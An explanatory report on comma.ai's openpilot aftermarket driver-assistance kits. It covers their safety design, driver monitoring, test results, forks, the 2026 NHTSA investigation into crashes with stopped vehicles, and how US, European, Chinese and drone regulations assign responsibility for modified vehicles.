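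Limits on speed control vary by car. An early version for Toyotas capped automatic braking at 0.3 g, or 2.9 m/s², and acceleration at half that. Steering torque had to take at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum. At 0.3 g, a car at 30 m/s needs about ten seconds and 153 metres to stop, whereas a hard stop on a dry road takes less than 60 metres. The cap on braking protects the people behind from a sudden, needless stop, but it also means that the software must respond to a stationary vehicle from a long way off, or the driver must brake. Comma.ai's documentation lists stationary vehicles in the same lane among the situations that openpilot may not handle. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes a federal investigation into this problem.

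A separate board called the panda enforces the limits. It has its own small processor and sits between the main computer and the car's network, so every command must pass through it. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older post on comma.ai's blog, explains that the panda lets commands through only after the driver has turned on cruise control, and blocks them as soon as the driver cancels cruise control or touches the brake. The panda also checks commands against limits written for each make of car. According to *Welcome to panda*, the board's safety code comes from opendbc.

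Because the board is so important, the developers test its code by adding small errors and checking that each one makes at least one test fail. In 2026 they cut this procedure from 45 minutes to 30 seconds, making it practical to run after every change.

The panda stops the software from jerking the wheel or overriding the brake pedal, but it does not check whether the road ahead is clear, so its rules allow a car to drive smoothly into a stopped vehicle. The blog post's conclusion that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and that owners can therefore experiment with the network freely, is true only in a narrow sense.

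The post also argues that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", since the driver is supposed to be ready. 汽车商业评论 counters that suddenly ending steering assistance at high speed isn't necessarily the safest response. The objection seems right to the extent that drivers stop paying attention, which depends partly on the other half of the safety design.

### Watching the driver

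A camera in the device faces the driver, and a neural network estimates where the driver is looking and whether they are using a phone. If the driver seems distracted, openpilot first shows a warning and then sounds an alert. This monitoring runs on the main computer, so the panda, the separate safety board, does not enforce attention.

In a 2026 release, comma.ai retrained the phone detector. The developers asked a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images, whether each driver was using a phone, and trained the smaller detector on its answers. On 1,000 images labelled by people, these answers were more accurate than labels from the previous method. The release also lets drivers look further to the side when steering through a bend, which removed about 7% of all alerts.

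The company then compared phone use on 71 devices over 60 days before the change and 20 days after. Phone use fell significantly while openpilot was on, and slightly while it was off. The result is encouraging, but the comparison had no control group, and the devices were all running test versions of the software, so their owners were probably enthusiasts. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the comparison.

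Openpilot's response to a driver who ignores every alert depends on the car. If openpilot controls both steering and speed, it can slow the car down. If the factory cruise control manages the speed, openpilot may be able to do little more than keep warning the driver or stop steering, according to 汽车商业评论.

### Why the car's own equipment matters

Owners usually install the comma four themselves. They remove trim near the mirror, unplug the factory's forward camera, connect a cable made for their car model, and fix the device to the windscreen. Comma.ai says this takes 15 minutes, though on some cars the connector is under the dashboard. The device sends the messages that the factory's driver-assist system would otherwise send, so it only works in cars that have such a system.

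Even where openpilot has full control, cars respond differently. In 2026 the company added a standard test in which the car makes gentle swerves at 20 and 30 mph and the software compares the sideways acceleration it commanded with the acceleration the car produced. A Tesla Model Y followed the commands closely. A Kia EV6 lagged behind because its steering system limits how quickly the wheel can turn. The same plan would therefore produce a slightly different path in each car.

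Official support mainly covers cars sold in the United States, and a model with the same name elsewhere may have different electronics. A car can gain support even after its maker has gone out of business. Tsui (2026) reports in *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* that comma.ai has now supplied hands-free driving for the electric car.

### How well it drives

The best-known independent result for openpilot dates from November 2020, when Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, ranked it above every other driver-assistance system on the market, including Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise. *VSRQ* (2023), a paper on assessing vehicle risk, gives openpilot's score as 78. The score reflects how well the system kept the driver attentive as well as how well it steered. The test used the comma two, a device that its maker has since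 replaced three times, and competing systems have changed at least as much.

In a record attempt in April 2024, a team drove a 2017 Toyota Prius with a comma 3X, the predecessor of the comma four, from the east coast of the United States to the west in 43 hours and 18 minutes. They reported 98.4% autonomy. If that is a share of the time, people drove for about 42 minutes. A single trip is weak evidence of how a system handles rare dangers, since the system could repeat it many times before meeting a car stopped in its lane.

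In November 2026, Gao, Liu and colleagues gave a recent openpilot model a much harder test in *Lao Siji*, using a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recorded video. The model has about 382 million parameters, most of them in its vision network. It scored zero on any of the 433 scenes in which the car caused a collision, left the road, or strayed 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise the score depended on how far the car got. The researchers then trained modified versions and repeated the test.

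| Version | Scenes scored zero | Left the road or route | Hit the vehicle in front | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 247 | 132 | 38 | 77 |
| After extra training on recorded human driving | 91 | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| Lao Siji, after practice in the simulator | 35 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| Lao Siji without the speed limit based on the vehicle ahead | 103 | 19 | 76 | 8 |

Openpilot as shipped failed in 57% of the scenes, but its average score of 0.377 was the highest of the five models that had not trained in such a simulator. The other four came from academic research on full self-driving. Some scenes included junctions, where openpilot cannot turn because it is designed to follow a lane. The setup also lacked the supervising driver on whom a Level 2 system relies, and it used the researchers' own program to turn the model's plan into motion. The 57% failure rate is good evidence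 that the shipped model cannot drive unsupervised in towns, but given these conditions it is not an estimate of how often openpilot fails on a motorway.

In a second simulator, openpilot had the best collision score of the seven models tested but completed only 22% of its routes. It often stopped, which made collisions less likely.

Openpilot keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with a conventional rule that uses the network's estimate of that vehicle. When the researchers removed the rule from their own version, front collisions rose from 15 to 76 (last row of the table). Much of the system's safety in traffic therefore seems to depend on one estimate and a fairly simple formula.

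Gao and colleagues also showed how little time and computing others need to build on the published model. They left the vision network unchanged, and collecting data and training took about 36 hours on one graphics card. Their version came third in an international simulator competition run by the chipmaker Nvidia. The table probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because they used the 433 scenes to choose their final design, but the competition used scenes they had not seen. They have not tested their version on a road.

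### Forks and their users

Many owners run a fork instead of the official software. A fork can change the display, the driving features, the choice of neural network or the control logic, so two identical devices may drive differently.

People use forks mainly to get features or support for cars that comma.ai doesn't offer. FrogPilot is a prominent fork. FrogAi's *FrogPilot November-1st,-2025* (2025), a set of release notes, lists added support for the 2022 Ford Edge and the 2024 Acura RDX, along with fixes to a feature that adjusts speed for bends and another that handles speed limits. Official openpilot does not detect speed limits.

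The same notes include a fix for a more worrying fault, in which "Always On Lateral", a feature that keeps the steering assistance active, failed to switch off when openpilot crashed. Owners who had not installed FrogPilot's update still had the fault.

Comma.ai tries to keep forks within its safety design. Fork developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive commands. If they change the safety code, they must keep the full set of tests, pass all of them, and stop using the openpilot trademark. The company bans from its servers anyone who develops or uses a fork that breaks these rules. This penalty is fairly weak, because the driving software runs on the device in the car and a banned owner mostly loses online services. 快科技 reports that some forks bypass some of the official version's safety restrictions.

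### Kits in China and for lorries

Products like this are rare in China, even though the country has many driver-assistance suppliers. According to 汽车商业评论, most of them sell to carmakers. Aftermarket devices there usually warn of collisions, detect tired drivers or help companies manage commercial fleets, and seldom control a passenger car's steering and speed. Some workshops will add the factory's adaptive cruise control or lane centring to a model sold without it, using parts the carmaker designed for the car. The job is less convenient than a 15-minute installation because it generally involves new parts, professional calibration and software changes.

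Comma.ai offers lorry owners even less choice. Its list of brands includes MAN, a German company best known for heavy lorries, but the MAN vehicles it supports are delivery vans. A loaded lorry takes longer to stop than a family car and has less room in its lane, so it would need different limits.

Some Chinese enthusiasts build their own systems. 快科技 reports that some owners run openpilot on a phone instead of buying the $999 device. ifanr's *AMD YES！老哥给老车插上显卡，手搓「真智驾」* (2026) describes an owner who put an AMD graphics card in an old car for home-made driver assistance. A faster processor lets an owner run a larger neural network.

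## What the crashes with aftermarket driver assistance show

On 21 September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices after five crashes in which cars carrying them ran into slow or stopped vehicles in their own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes. According to Lambert, four of the five injured another 11 people, some seriously. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* gives a total of 14 injuries, which includes the three people who died.

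The investigation, Preliminary Evaluation PE26007, covers openpilot and about 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA collects crash reports and test records, then either closes the case or begins a more detailed engineering analysis, which may end in a recall. NHTSA has not found a defect so far, but from its early reading of the data, it says openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". Lambert notes that the agency also quotes comma.ai's advertising, including a promise that the software can drive for hours without intervention, although the company's fine print requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over.

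The preliminary evaluation was probably still open in early December 2026. An engineering analysis would appear as a new entry on NHTSA's list of investigations, and none of the ten newest entries, which went back to 23 October, concerned comma.ai. These cases can take a long time. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in poor visibility in October 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis 17 months later, in March 2026.

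IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site TechCrunch, states that neither Comma.ai nor George Hotz, who stepped back from running the company day to day in 2022, answered TechCrunch's request for comment. But the company had filed a report with NHTSA on the best-documented of the five crashes.

### The Louisiana crash

In February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 carrying a comma device drove into an unoccupied police car on a highway in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. Police had left the marked Gonzales Police Department car in the left lane with its emergency lights on while they dealt with another accident.

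Journalists linked the state police's account to an entry in NHTSA's crash data because the details matched. In that entry, comma.ai says that the device "appears" to have been running third-party software, which suggests that the company was not certain. IT之家 and 快科技 identify the software as FrogPilot, the fork that had fixed a fault in its "Always On Lateral" steering feature a few months earlier. Comma.ai probably has the best data on what its devices run, but it benefits if the fault is in someone else's code.

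Even if the car was running FrogPilot, the fork may not have caused the crash. It is unclear from the police account whether the software was controlling the car's speed. The Always On Lateral feature can keep the steering active while the driver controls the speed, and in that case nobody should have expected the software to brake. There is no public evidence that the driver was using the feature. The fork might also have used comma.ai's own neural network to detect vehicles ahead, in which case official openpilot might have hit the police car too.

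### On, engaged and at fault

NHTSA says that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", so it may not have been controlling the car in all of them. A device that is on may only be recording video and monitoring the driver. An engaged device sends commands to the car, perhaps only for steering while the factory cruise control handles speed.

The two systems can also share sensors. In *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, an article for owners of Rivian electric vehicles, Castillo (2026) recalls owners' early reports that openpilot relied on the Rivian's own radar to keep its distance. Castillo had not checked whether this was still true. If it was, a failure to detect a stopped car could start with a sensor that the carmaker chose and tested.

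Even if the system was engaged, it may not be at fault, because a Level 2 design leaves some events to the driver. To find fault, investigators have to decide what the system should have done, for example whether it should have recognized the vehicle or detected that the driver was not watching.

汽车商业评论 gives details of three of the five crashes.

| Crash | What happened | What is known about the system's role |
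|---|---|---|
| Missouri, September 2025, 2020 Honda Accord | Hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injury | The driver had set the cruise speed to 80 mph and fallen asleep, according to a police report and lawsuit papers cited by Honda |
| Louisiana, February 2026, 2022 Toyota RAV4 | Hit an empty police car with its lights on; two people died | The device appears to have been running a fork |
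| Utah, July 2026, 2021 Toyota Corolla | Hit a saloon stopped ahead near Mona at about 56 mph | The car had openpilot |

Lambert found four of the five reports in NHTSA's public data. Only the one about the Louisiana crash involved a death, so the missing report is probably about the other fatal crash, in which one person died.

The Missouri driver was failing to supervise, which is the situation driver monitoring is designed for. Investigators need to know whether the monitoring was working, whether it detected the driver's closed eyes, what warnings it gave, and whether the device could slow the car or only steer it. Many factory lane-keeping systems require hands on the wheel and stop steering if the driver ignores the warnings. Such a system might have woken the driver or sent the car off the road.

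### Why a stopped vehicle is hard to handle

Carmakers have had trouble getting adaptive cruise control to respond to stopped vehicles since they first sold it. Many factory systems use radar, which measures an object's speed well but its direction less precisely. To a moving car's radar, a parked vehicle approaches at the same speed as a bridge or a road sign. A system that reacted to every such reflection would constantly brake for no reason, so engineers have often programmed cruise control to give little weight to objects it has never detected moving.

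Cameras have a different problem, because the software has to work out from a series of small images whether a distant car is moving. A car 1.8 metres wide and 170 metres away spans about 0.6 degrees, slightly more than the full moon. Its image stays the same size if it is travelling at the same speed as the camera, but grows by more than a fifth in one second if it is stationary and the camera approaches at 70 mph. A lorry in between can hide the stopped car until the lorry changes lane. The network probably also has few examples to learn from, because people seldom approach a stationary car at full speed on a motorway.

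How early the software must detect the vehicle depends on the cap on its braking. If a car slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*, its stopping distance is

d = v²/2a

Under the early Toyota braking cap of 0.3 g (2.94 m/s²), a car at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) needs 31.3² ÷ 5.88, or about 166 metres, to stop. The table below also shows the distances for a higher cap of 3.5 m/s² and for a human braking hard on a dry road at 8 m/s².

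| Speed | Braking at 0.3 g | Braking at 3.5 m/s² | Hard stop at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 mph | 106 m | 90 m | 39 m |
| 70 mph | 166 m | 140 m | 61 m |
| 82 mph | 228 m | 192 m | 84 m |

These distances leave out the distance travelled before braking starts, which is 31 metres for every second at 70 mph. If the software began to brake at 0.3 g with a stopped car 100 metres ahead, the moving car would still hit it at about 44 mph. A driver who reached full braking within a second of that point would stop with about 7 metres to spare.

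The cap matters only if the system brakes. The Accord in Missouri had its cruise speed set at 80 mph and hit the vehicle ahead at about 82, so it had apparently not slowed, and a higher cap would have made no difference. Either nothing detected the vehicle or nothing responded to it.

### The same crash with factory systems

Ford's BlueCruise is the closest comparison, because it also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and watches them with a camera. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two BlueCruise crashes that happened eight days apart. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

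On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E going 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and killed both drivers. Both crashes happened at night, and in both, the vehicle in front of the Ford had swerved around the obstruction moments earlier. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before the impact.

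The NTSB partly blamed the drivers. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's central screen and relied too heavily on the automation. The driver of the stopped Honda was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed to the crash. In Philadelphia, the driver was speeding and impaired, and had probably been using a phone. The investigators also criticised Ford's driver monitoring. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look mostly at the screen without triggering the alert. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of the road. Openpilot's phone detector should help with the second problem if it works as well as comma.ai reports.

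In *Partial automation safeguards*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had rated BlueCruise on the Mach-E poor overall, but acceptable for driver monitoring and good for attention reminders. The acceptable rating for monitoring did not mean that the system would catch the behaviour that the NTSB found in San Antonio.

According to the NTSB, the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness was probably beyond what the Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle at the time. A recent federal safety standard covers such situations. The Board also objected that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard when a crash is imminent. If a car has a retrofit, investigators have to find out whether that factory system was still working.

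In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assist system, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. Krisher (2021) reported that the crashes had injured 17 people and killed one, and that the investigation covered 765,000 cars. The Louisiana crash follows the same pattern. NHTSA's engineering analysis lasted from June 2022 to April 2024. *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* (2024) reports that NHTSA concluded Autopilot had been involved in at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers misused it in ways that Tesla should have foreseen. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. A Verge article reports that NHTSA found drivers reacted late or not at all in crashes across all versions of Tesla's hardware. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where the system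 would operate.

Newer systems can fail in other ways. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that also handles junctions. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, many involving red lights or the wrong side of the road, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries among them. The agency is asking whether some manoeuvres were too sudden for a driver to supervise. An attentive driver can usually see a stopped car from some way off, but has little chance of correcting a car that unexpectedly pulls away at a red light.

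### How NHTSA learns about crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has relied heavily on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires certain manufacturers and operators to report some crashes of vehicles with Level 2 or higher automation. For Level 2, the rule covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. A driver travelling at 70 mph could switch the system off more than half a mile before a crash, and the crash could still appear in the data. A report is therefore weak evidence that the system was engaged at impact.

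Crashes can also be missing from the data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that a manufacturer has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it. Ford learned of the San Antonio death two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia deaths after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars but had not designed the system to send crash information. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete, and that manufacturers differ in how many crashes they report and in how they learn of them. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was filing its reports on time.

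Companies may also keep three fields of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed the feature for, and the written description of the crash. Hiding the version of a factory system mainly inconveniences researchers, but for a retrofit, the version can be the field that shows whether the car was running a fork.

Kits also complicate crash reporting, since both the carmaker and the kit's maker may hear of a crash, or neither may. Honda's information about the Missouri crash came from a police report and a lawsuit, which suggests that a less serious accident could easily go unnoticed. An owner who blames themselves for a minor collision has little reason to tell comma.ai.

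### Three deaths in 400 million miles

Comma.ai was reporting more than 400 million miles of use when the investigation began. Three deaths over that distance make

3 ÷ 400 million × 100 million = 0.75 deaths per 100 million miles

The rate for all US roads was about 1.2 in 2024. On these figures, cars with comma devices look more than a third safer than average, but there are several reasons to give the comparison very little weight.

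The three deaths are only those NHTSA knows about from one type of crash. The investigation does not cover cars that leave the road or hit somebody crossing it. One more crash that killed two people would raise the rate to 1.25.

The mileage is also a problem because it appears to include distance driven with openpilot off and with devices older than the three models under investigation. If openpilot was engaged for half the distance, and in both fatal crashes, the rate while engaged would be 1.5.

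The national average also includes motorcycles, old cars without modern airbags, and pedestrians on city streets. Owners of comma devices drive fairly recent cars and probably use openpilot mostly on motorways, where Americans die at roughly half the average rate per mile. Compared with the motorway rate of about 0.6, the rate of 0.75 looks slightly worse instead of better.

The deaths came from only two crashes, too few to show whether openpilot is safer than ordinary driving even if the data were perfect. The standard 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the national figure is roughly 1.1. The data are therefore consistent with openpilot being much safer than ordinary driving or considerably more dangerous.

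The figure also combines official releases, forks and neural networks from several years, so a fault in one fork might barely change the overall rate even if it were dangerous to that fork's users. The rate measures the driver, the car and the software together, so a careful owner who corrects many mistakes makes the software look better than it is.

### Which failures belong to retrofits

Level 2 systems in general can run into a stopped vehicle while the driver fails to react. This has happened with Ford's and Tesla's systems, which the carmakers designed for their own cars. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot in Delray Beach, Florida, drove into a lorry crossing its path, and Fortune (2022) reports that neither the driver nor the system braked. Removing comma.ai from the market would leave this problem in millions of other cars.

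Much of the problem comes from how people respond to a system that usually works. 汽车商业评论 argues that months of smooth driving build a driver's trust without revealing the system's limits, since stopped vehicles in the lane are rare. Driver monitoring may add to that trust if people assume the device will warn them when they stop paying attention. This argument applies equally to BlueCruise. Design still seems to make a difference, though, because NHTSA singled out Tesla's checks on drivers as weaker than its competitors'. Openpilot's camera-based monitoring is arguably stricter than Tesla's was then, but openpilot is similarly permissive about where drivers may use it.

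Adding the system after sale creates other difficulties. Where openpilot shares control with the factory cruise control, neither company may have tested the combination on the owner's particular car. A fork adds a third developer. When the NTSB examined the Fords, it had a single manufacturer and a known system to deal with, and it still found important data missing. After a crash with a comma device, investigators need the exact version of the fork, the device's logs and the car's own records, and must match the times in the logs and records.

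None of this shows that retrofits crash more often than factory systems. A track test could provide better evidence than crash counts. Engineers could drive the same model of RAV4 towards a dummy car with Toyota's own system, with official openpilot, and with the version of FrogPilot current in February 2026, and record when each began to brake. If all three braked too late, the retrofit would not be the main problem. If only FrogPilot did, investigators would know to look for a specific change in its code.

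## Who answers for a vehicle modified after certification

If a track test showed that FrogPilot braked too late and Toyota's own system did not, somebody would have to correct the fork on every device that runs it. An authority can only order a correction from a person or company with a legal duty, and most such duties fall on people who make or sell vehicles and parts.

The phrase "never certified for it" covers three situations, and responsibility differs among them. In Europe, a government authority approved the car before sale, but without the added function. In the United States, the carmaker itself declared that the car met federal standards before the kit was added, and no authority approved the car. A small drone usually never needed a certificate, so adding an autopilot does not take it outside any approval.

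No US federal standard specifies how well a Level 2 driver-assistance system must hold a lane or respond to a stopped car. In its 2026 recommendations after the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB criticised the "overall lack of federal guidelines" for such systems. Toyota's own lane centring is therefore no more certified for that job than openpilot is. However, the buyer of a factory system has a large company with a clear duty to repair it.

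### What American law asks of makers, workshops and owners

The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023), which dates back to a 1966 act of Congress. NHTSA writes federal safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. The carmaker determines for itself that a model meets them, then labels each car as compliant. NHTSA does not have to inspect the car first, and any check comes later. In 2026 it opened an inquiry into the basis for Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. According to Pulse 2.0's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla Cybercab Self-Certification Following Austin Deployment*, Tesla had already put the driverless cars into commercial service.

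The law also covers "motor vehicle equipment", which the U.S. Code defines to include accessories and parts "manufactured or sold for replacement or improvement" of a car's original components. A steering device with a cable made for a Honda Civic fits that description well. Some equipment, such as tyres and lamps, has its own federal standards, but driver-assist kits have none, so comma.ai has no standard to certify its kits against.

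A maker whose equipment has a safety defect must notify owners and either repair or replace it for free or refund its price, according to the legal summary site PolicyRisk. NHTSA can order the notification if the maker disputes the defect. The law treats a defect in original equipment as a defect in the car, so the carmaker is responsible for it. The maker of equipment added later is responsible for defects in that equipment, so Toyota does not have to recall a Corolla because its comma device is defective.

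A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a carmaker installed to meet a federal standard. It does not cover vehicle owners, so an owner who fits a kit at home does not breach it even if the kit disables a required device, though a workshop paid to do the same job might. Comma.ai is a manufacturer, so the ban would apply to the company too.

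The ban applies only to equipment that a standard required. Carmakers do not yet have to meet the new federal standard on automatic emergency braking, so a kit that switched off that feature in a 2022 car would probably not breach the ban, although NHTSA could still call the result a defect. Federal law otherwise places few requirements on owners. The states license drivers, register cars and prosecute bad driving.

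### Approval before sale

European countries use type approval, under which a carmaker may sell a model only after engineers have tested it against detailed regulations and a national authority has approved it. United Nations regulations, which European countries and Japan apply, cover lane-keeping steering and, since 2024, Level 2 systems that control steering and speed together. Officials therefore examine factory-installed systems of the kind openpilot adds.

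Owners also have duties under these systems. In Germany, a vehicle's operating permit lapses if a modification changes the approved type or is likely to endanger other people, and the owner must have the car inspected before using it again. China also approves models before sale, and its road traffic law forbids anyone to alter a vehicle's registered structure or features without permission. It is arguable whether adding a box on the windscreen and a cable counts as such a change.

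Rules like these help the police take one car off the road, but they are much less useful for correcting a fault in thousands of devices, which requires someone who can write and distribute the fix.

### The comma one

After a video of Comma.ai's first self-steering Acura appeared in December 2015, California's motor vehicle department accused the company of testing a self-driving car without a licence. In September 2016 George Hotz announced the comma one, a $999 kit for a few Honda and Acura models, and said it would go on sale by the end of the year.

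On 20 October the company published a defence of the kit's safety and legality, reproduced in full in Crowe's *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (2016). The company argued that the supported Honda already had lane keeping and adaptive cruise control and that the kit merely did both better, so it should be legal wherever Honda's system was. It also promised that the driver could override the kit immediately and that the kit's commands would be limited, two promises that still underlie openpilot's safety design. It said it had taken the limits from Honda's own system.

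A week later NHTSA sent comma.ai a letter and a special order, which is a formal demand for information. The agency used the same power in its 2021 *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc*. It encouraged comma.ai to delay selling the device until the company could ensure that it was safe. NHTSA did not accept that leaving responsibility with the driver settled the matter. It saw "a high likelihood that some drivers will use your product" in ways that went beyond its purpose, and nearly nine years later the driver in the Missouri crash fell asleep.

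The order had 15 questions, and Tatarevic (2016), in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, goes through them all. Several were routine, such as the launch date and the installation instructions. Others went to the core of the product:

- on which roads, at what speeds and in what traffic and weather the device was safe, and what testing supported the answer;
- how the company knew that the device would not interfere with the rest of the car;
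- what it would do in a car that the company did not support;
- whether it affected the car's compliance with federal standards, including the one on mirrors, because the device took the place of the rear-view mirror.

NHTSA set a deadline of 10 November for the answers and threatened a fine of $21,000 for each day they were late. The order did not ban the kit, although Fortune (2016) reported a warning that NHTSA could prohibit its sale if it proved defective. On 28 October Hotz complained on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats, and he cancelled the comma one.

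On 30 November comma.ai published openpilot's code and the plans for Neo, a device hobbyists could build. The company did not release the driving data needed to develop the algorithms, according to Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016). Hotz told reporters that NHTSA regulates only physical products that somebody sells, and that open-source software is "a whole lot more like speech".

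### Did regulation turn a product into free software?

Hotz's release of his self-driving software is usually described as a way to get around regulators. He encouraged that account, and the timing is consistent with it. *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016) names getting around regulators as one of two purposes of the release, and Nextgov reports that Hotz told neither NHTSA nor California's motor vehicle department about it beforehand.

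But NHTSA's order was only a demand for information. Tatarevic thought the company could have answered it in a day, which seems optimistic for the questions about testing. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that NHTSA was not trying to close the company and wanted the same things from it as from the rest of the industry. Hotz complained, in a quote in autoevolution's *George Hotz's Comma One Becomes Comma Neo, Is Available Online for Free*, that NHTSA demanded a user manual under oath before comma.ai had even taken pre-orders. This is a fair point about the burden on a small firm. But a company whose manual and test records were not ready would probably make the same complaint, and there is no public evidence on whether comma.ai's were ready.

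Comma.ai also had commercial reasons to publish. Hotz compared the plan to Android, which Google gives away to keep people on its network, and told Korosec that 100 home-built Neos would give comma.ai the second-largest self-driving network, after Tesla's. Its investors at Andreessen Horowitz liked the idea. Within half a day, people on the company's forum were working out how to adapt the code to an older Tesla Model S and a Ford Fusion. Hotz still hoped to ship a product through partners.

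Comma.ai went back to selling devices, and by January 2020 it had a comma two on sale for $999, the price of the cancelled kit. The order probably explains why the code came out when it did and why the company had no kit on sale that winter. It does much less to explain the lasting arrangement, in which comma.ai sells the hardware, gives away the program and improves it with customers' driving data, because that makes business sense even without a regulator.

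Hotz's legal claim is shakier. The statutory definition covers parts that somebody manufactured *or* sold, so giving a part away does not obviously take it outside the law. In September 2016, a month before the order, NHTSA also announced that it regards software, including aftermarket software, as vehicle equipment. Its 2026 investigation, PE26007, covers openpilot as well as the three devices, as 汽车商业评论 notes. Courts may disagree with the agency, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Whether free code alone is "equipment" remains untested.

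### Drones that never needed a certificate

Aviation authorities deal with small drones mainly by regulating flights. These are the basic rules in the United States and the European Union:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Weight limit for ordinary flights | 55 lb (25 kg) | 25 kg |
| Maximum height | 400 feet | 120 metres |
| Classes | Four categories, for flights over people only | C0 to C4, by weight and features, on a label from the maker |
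| Remote identification | Drones over 250 g, and lighter ones flown commercially | Classes C1 to C3, and any drone on a flight that needs special authorisation |
| Flying beyond the pilot's sight | Individual waiver | Authorisation, or a declaration for certain standard scenarios |

A drone with remote identification broadcasts an identifying number, its position and the position of the pilot or take-off point during flight, so that people nearby can tell whose it is. American makers declare to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new model does this. The owner of an older or home-built drone can instead attach a small broadcast module, or fly at one of the sites where the FAA does not require remote identification. So an owner who replaces a drone's factory electronics with a board running ArduPilot may also have to add a broadcast module to stay legal.

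European rules also restrict the automation itself. In the "open" category, which needs no authorisation, a drone may fly a programmed route only if the pilot can intervene at any time. The C4 class, meant for model aircraft, excludes automatic control apart from stabilisation and help after a lost radio link. Someone who loads route-following software onto a C4 aircraft can no longer rely on its class label. The aircraft then counts, roughly, as home-built and must stay at least 150 metres from residential and other built-up areas unless it weighs under 250 grams.

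The American rule on flying drones beyond the pilot's sight is about to change. The existing rule, Part 107, requires an operator to get an individual waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a significant limitation in disasters where the affected area stretches for dozens of miles. The FAA proposed a new Part 108 in August 2025. Congress had ordered a final version within 16 months, so it is due on 7 December 2026. It was still under White House review on 3 December, after nearly five months, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

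Part 108 would allow much bigger aircraft, up to 1,320 lb according to a comparison by the software company AirData, and would license organisations instead of individual pilots. Flights would stay below 400 feet and start from sites with controlled access, according to *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* in Inside Unmanned Systems. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. The FAA asked for further comments on this provision in January.

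The proposal would also make the rules for small drones more like those for cars, because manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet accepted technical standards. Anyone who later changed the autopilot would probably need the manufacturer, or someone willing to take its place, to vouch for the modified aircraft. Part 107 doesn't require anyone to do this, and leaves the pilot responsible for checking that the drone is safe to fly. The developers of ArduPilot and PX4 have no obligations to the FAA under that rule.

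### Suing over free software

A recall deals with devices still in use, but people who have already been hurt need liability law, which in the United States is mostly state law. When openpilot came out, IEEE Spectrum's *Who’s Liable for George Hotz’s Self-Driving Software?* reported that most of the several lawyers interviewed thought the user would pay after a crash. Openpilot's licence disclaims any warranty, and Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared code to published instructions, which the US constitution generally protects even when they are dangerous to follow.

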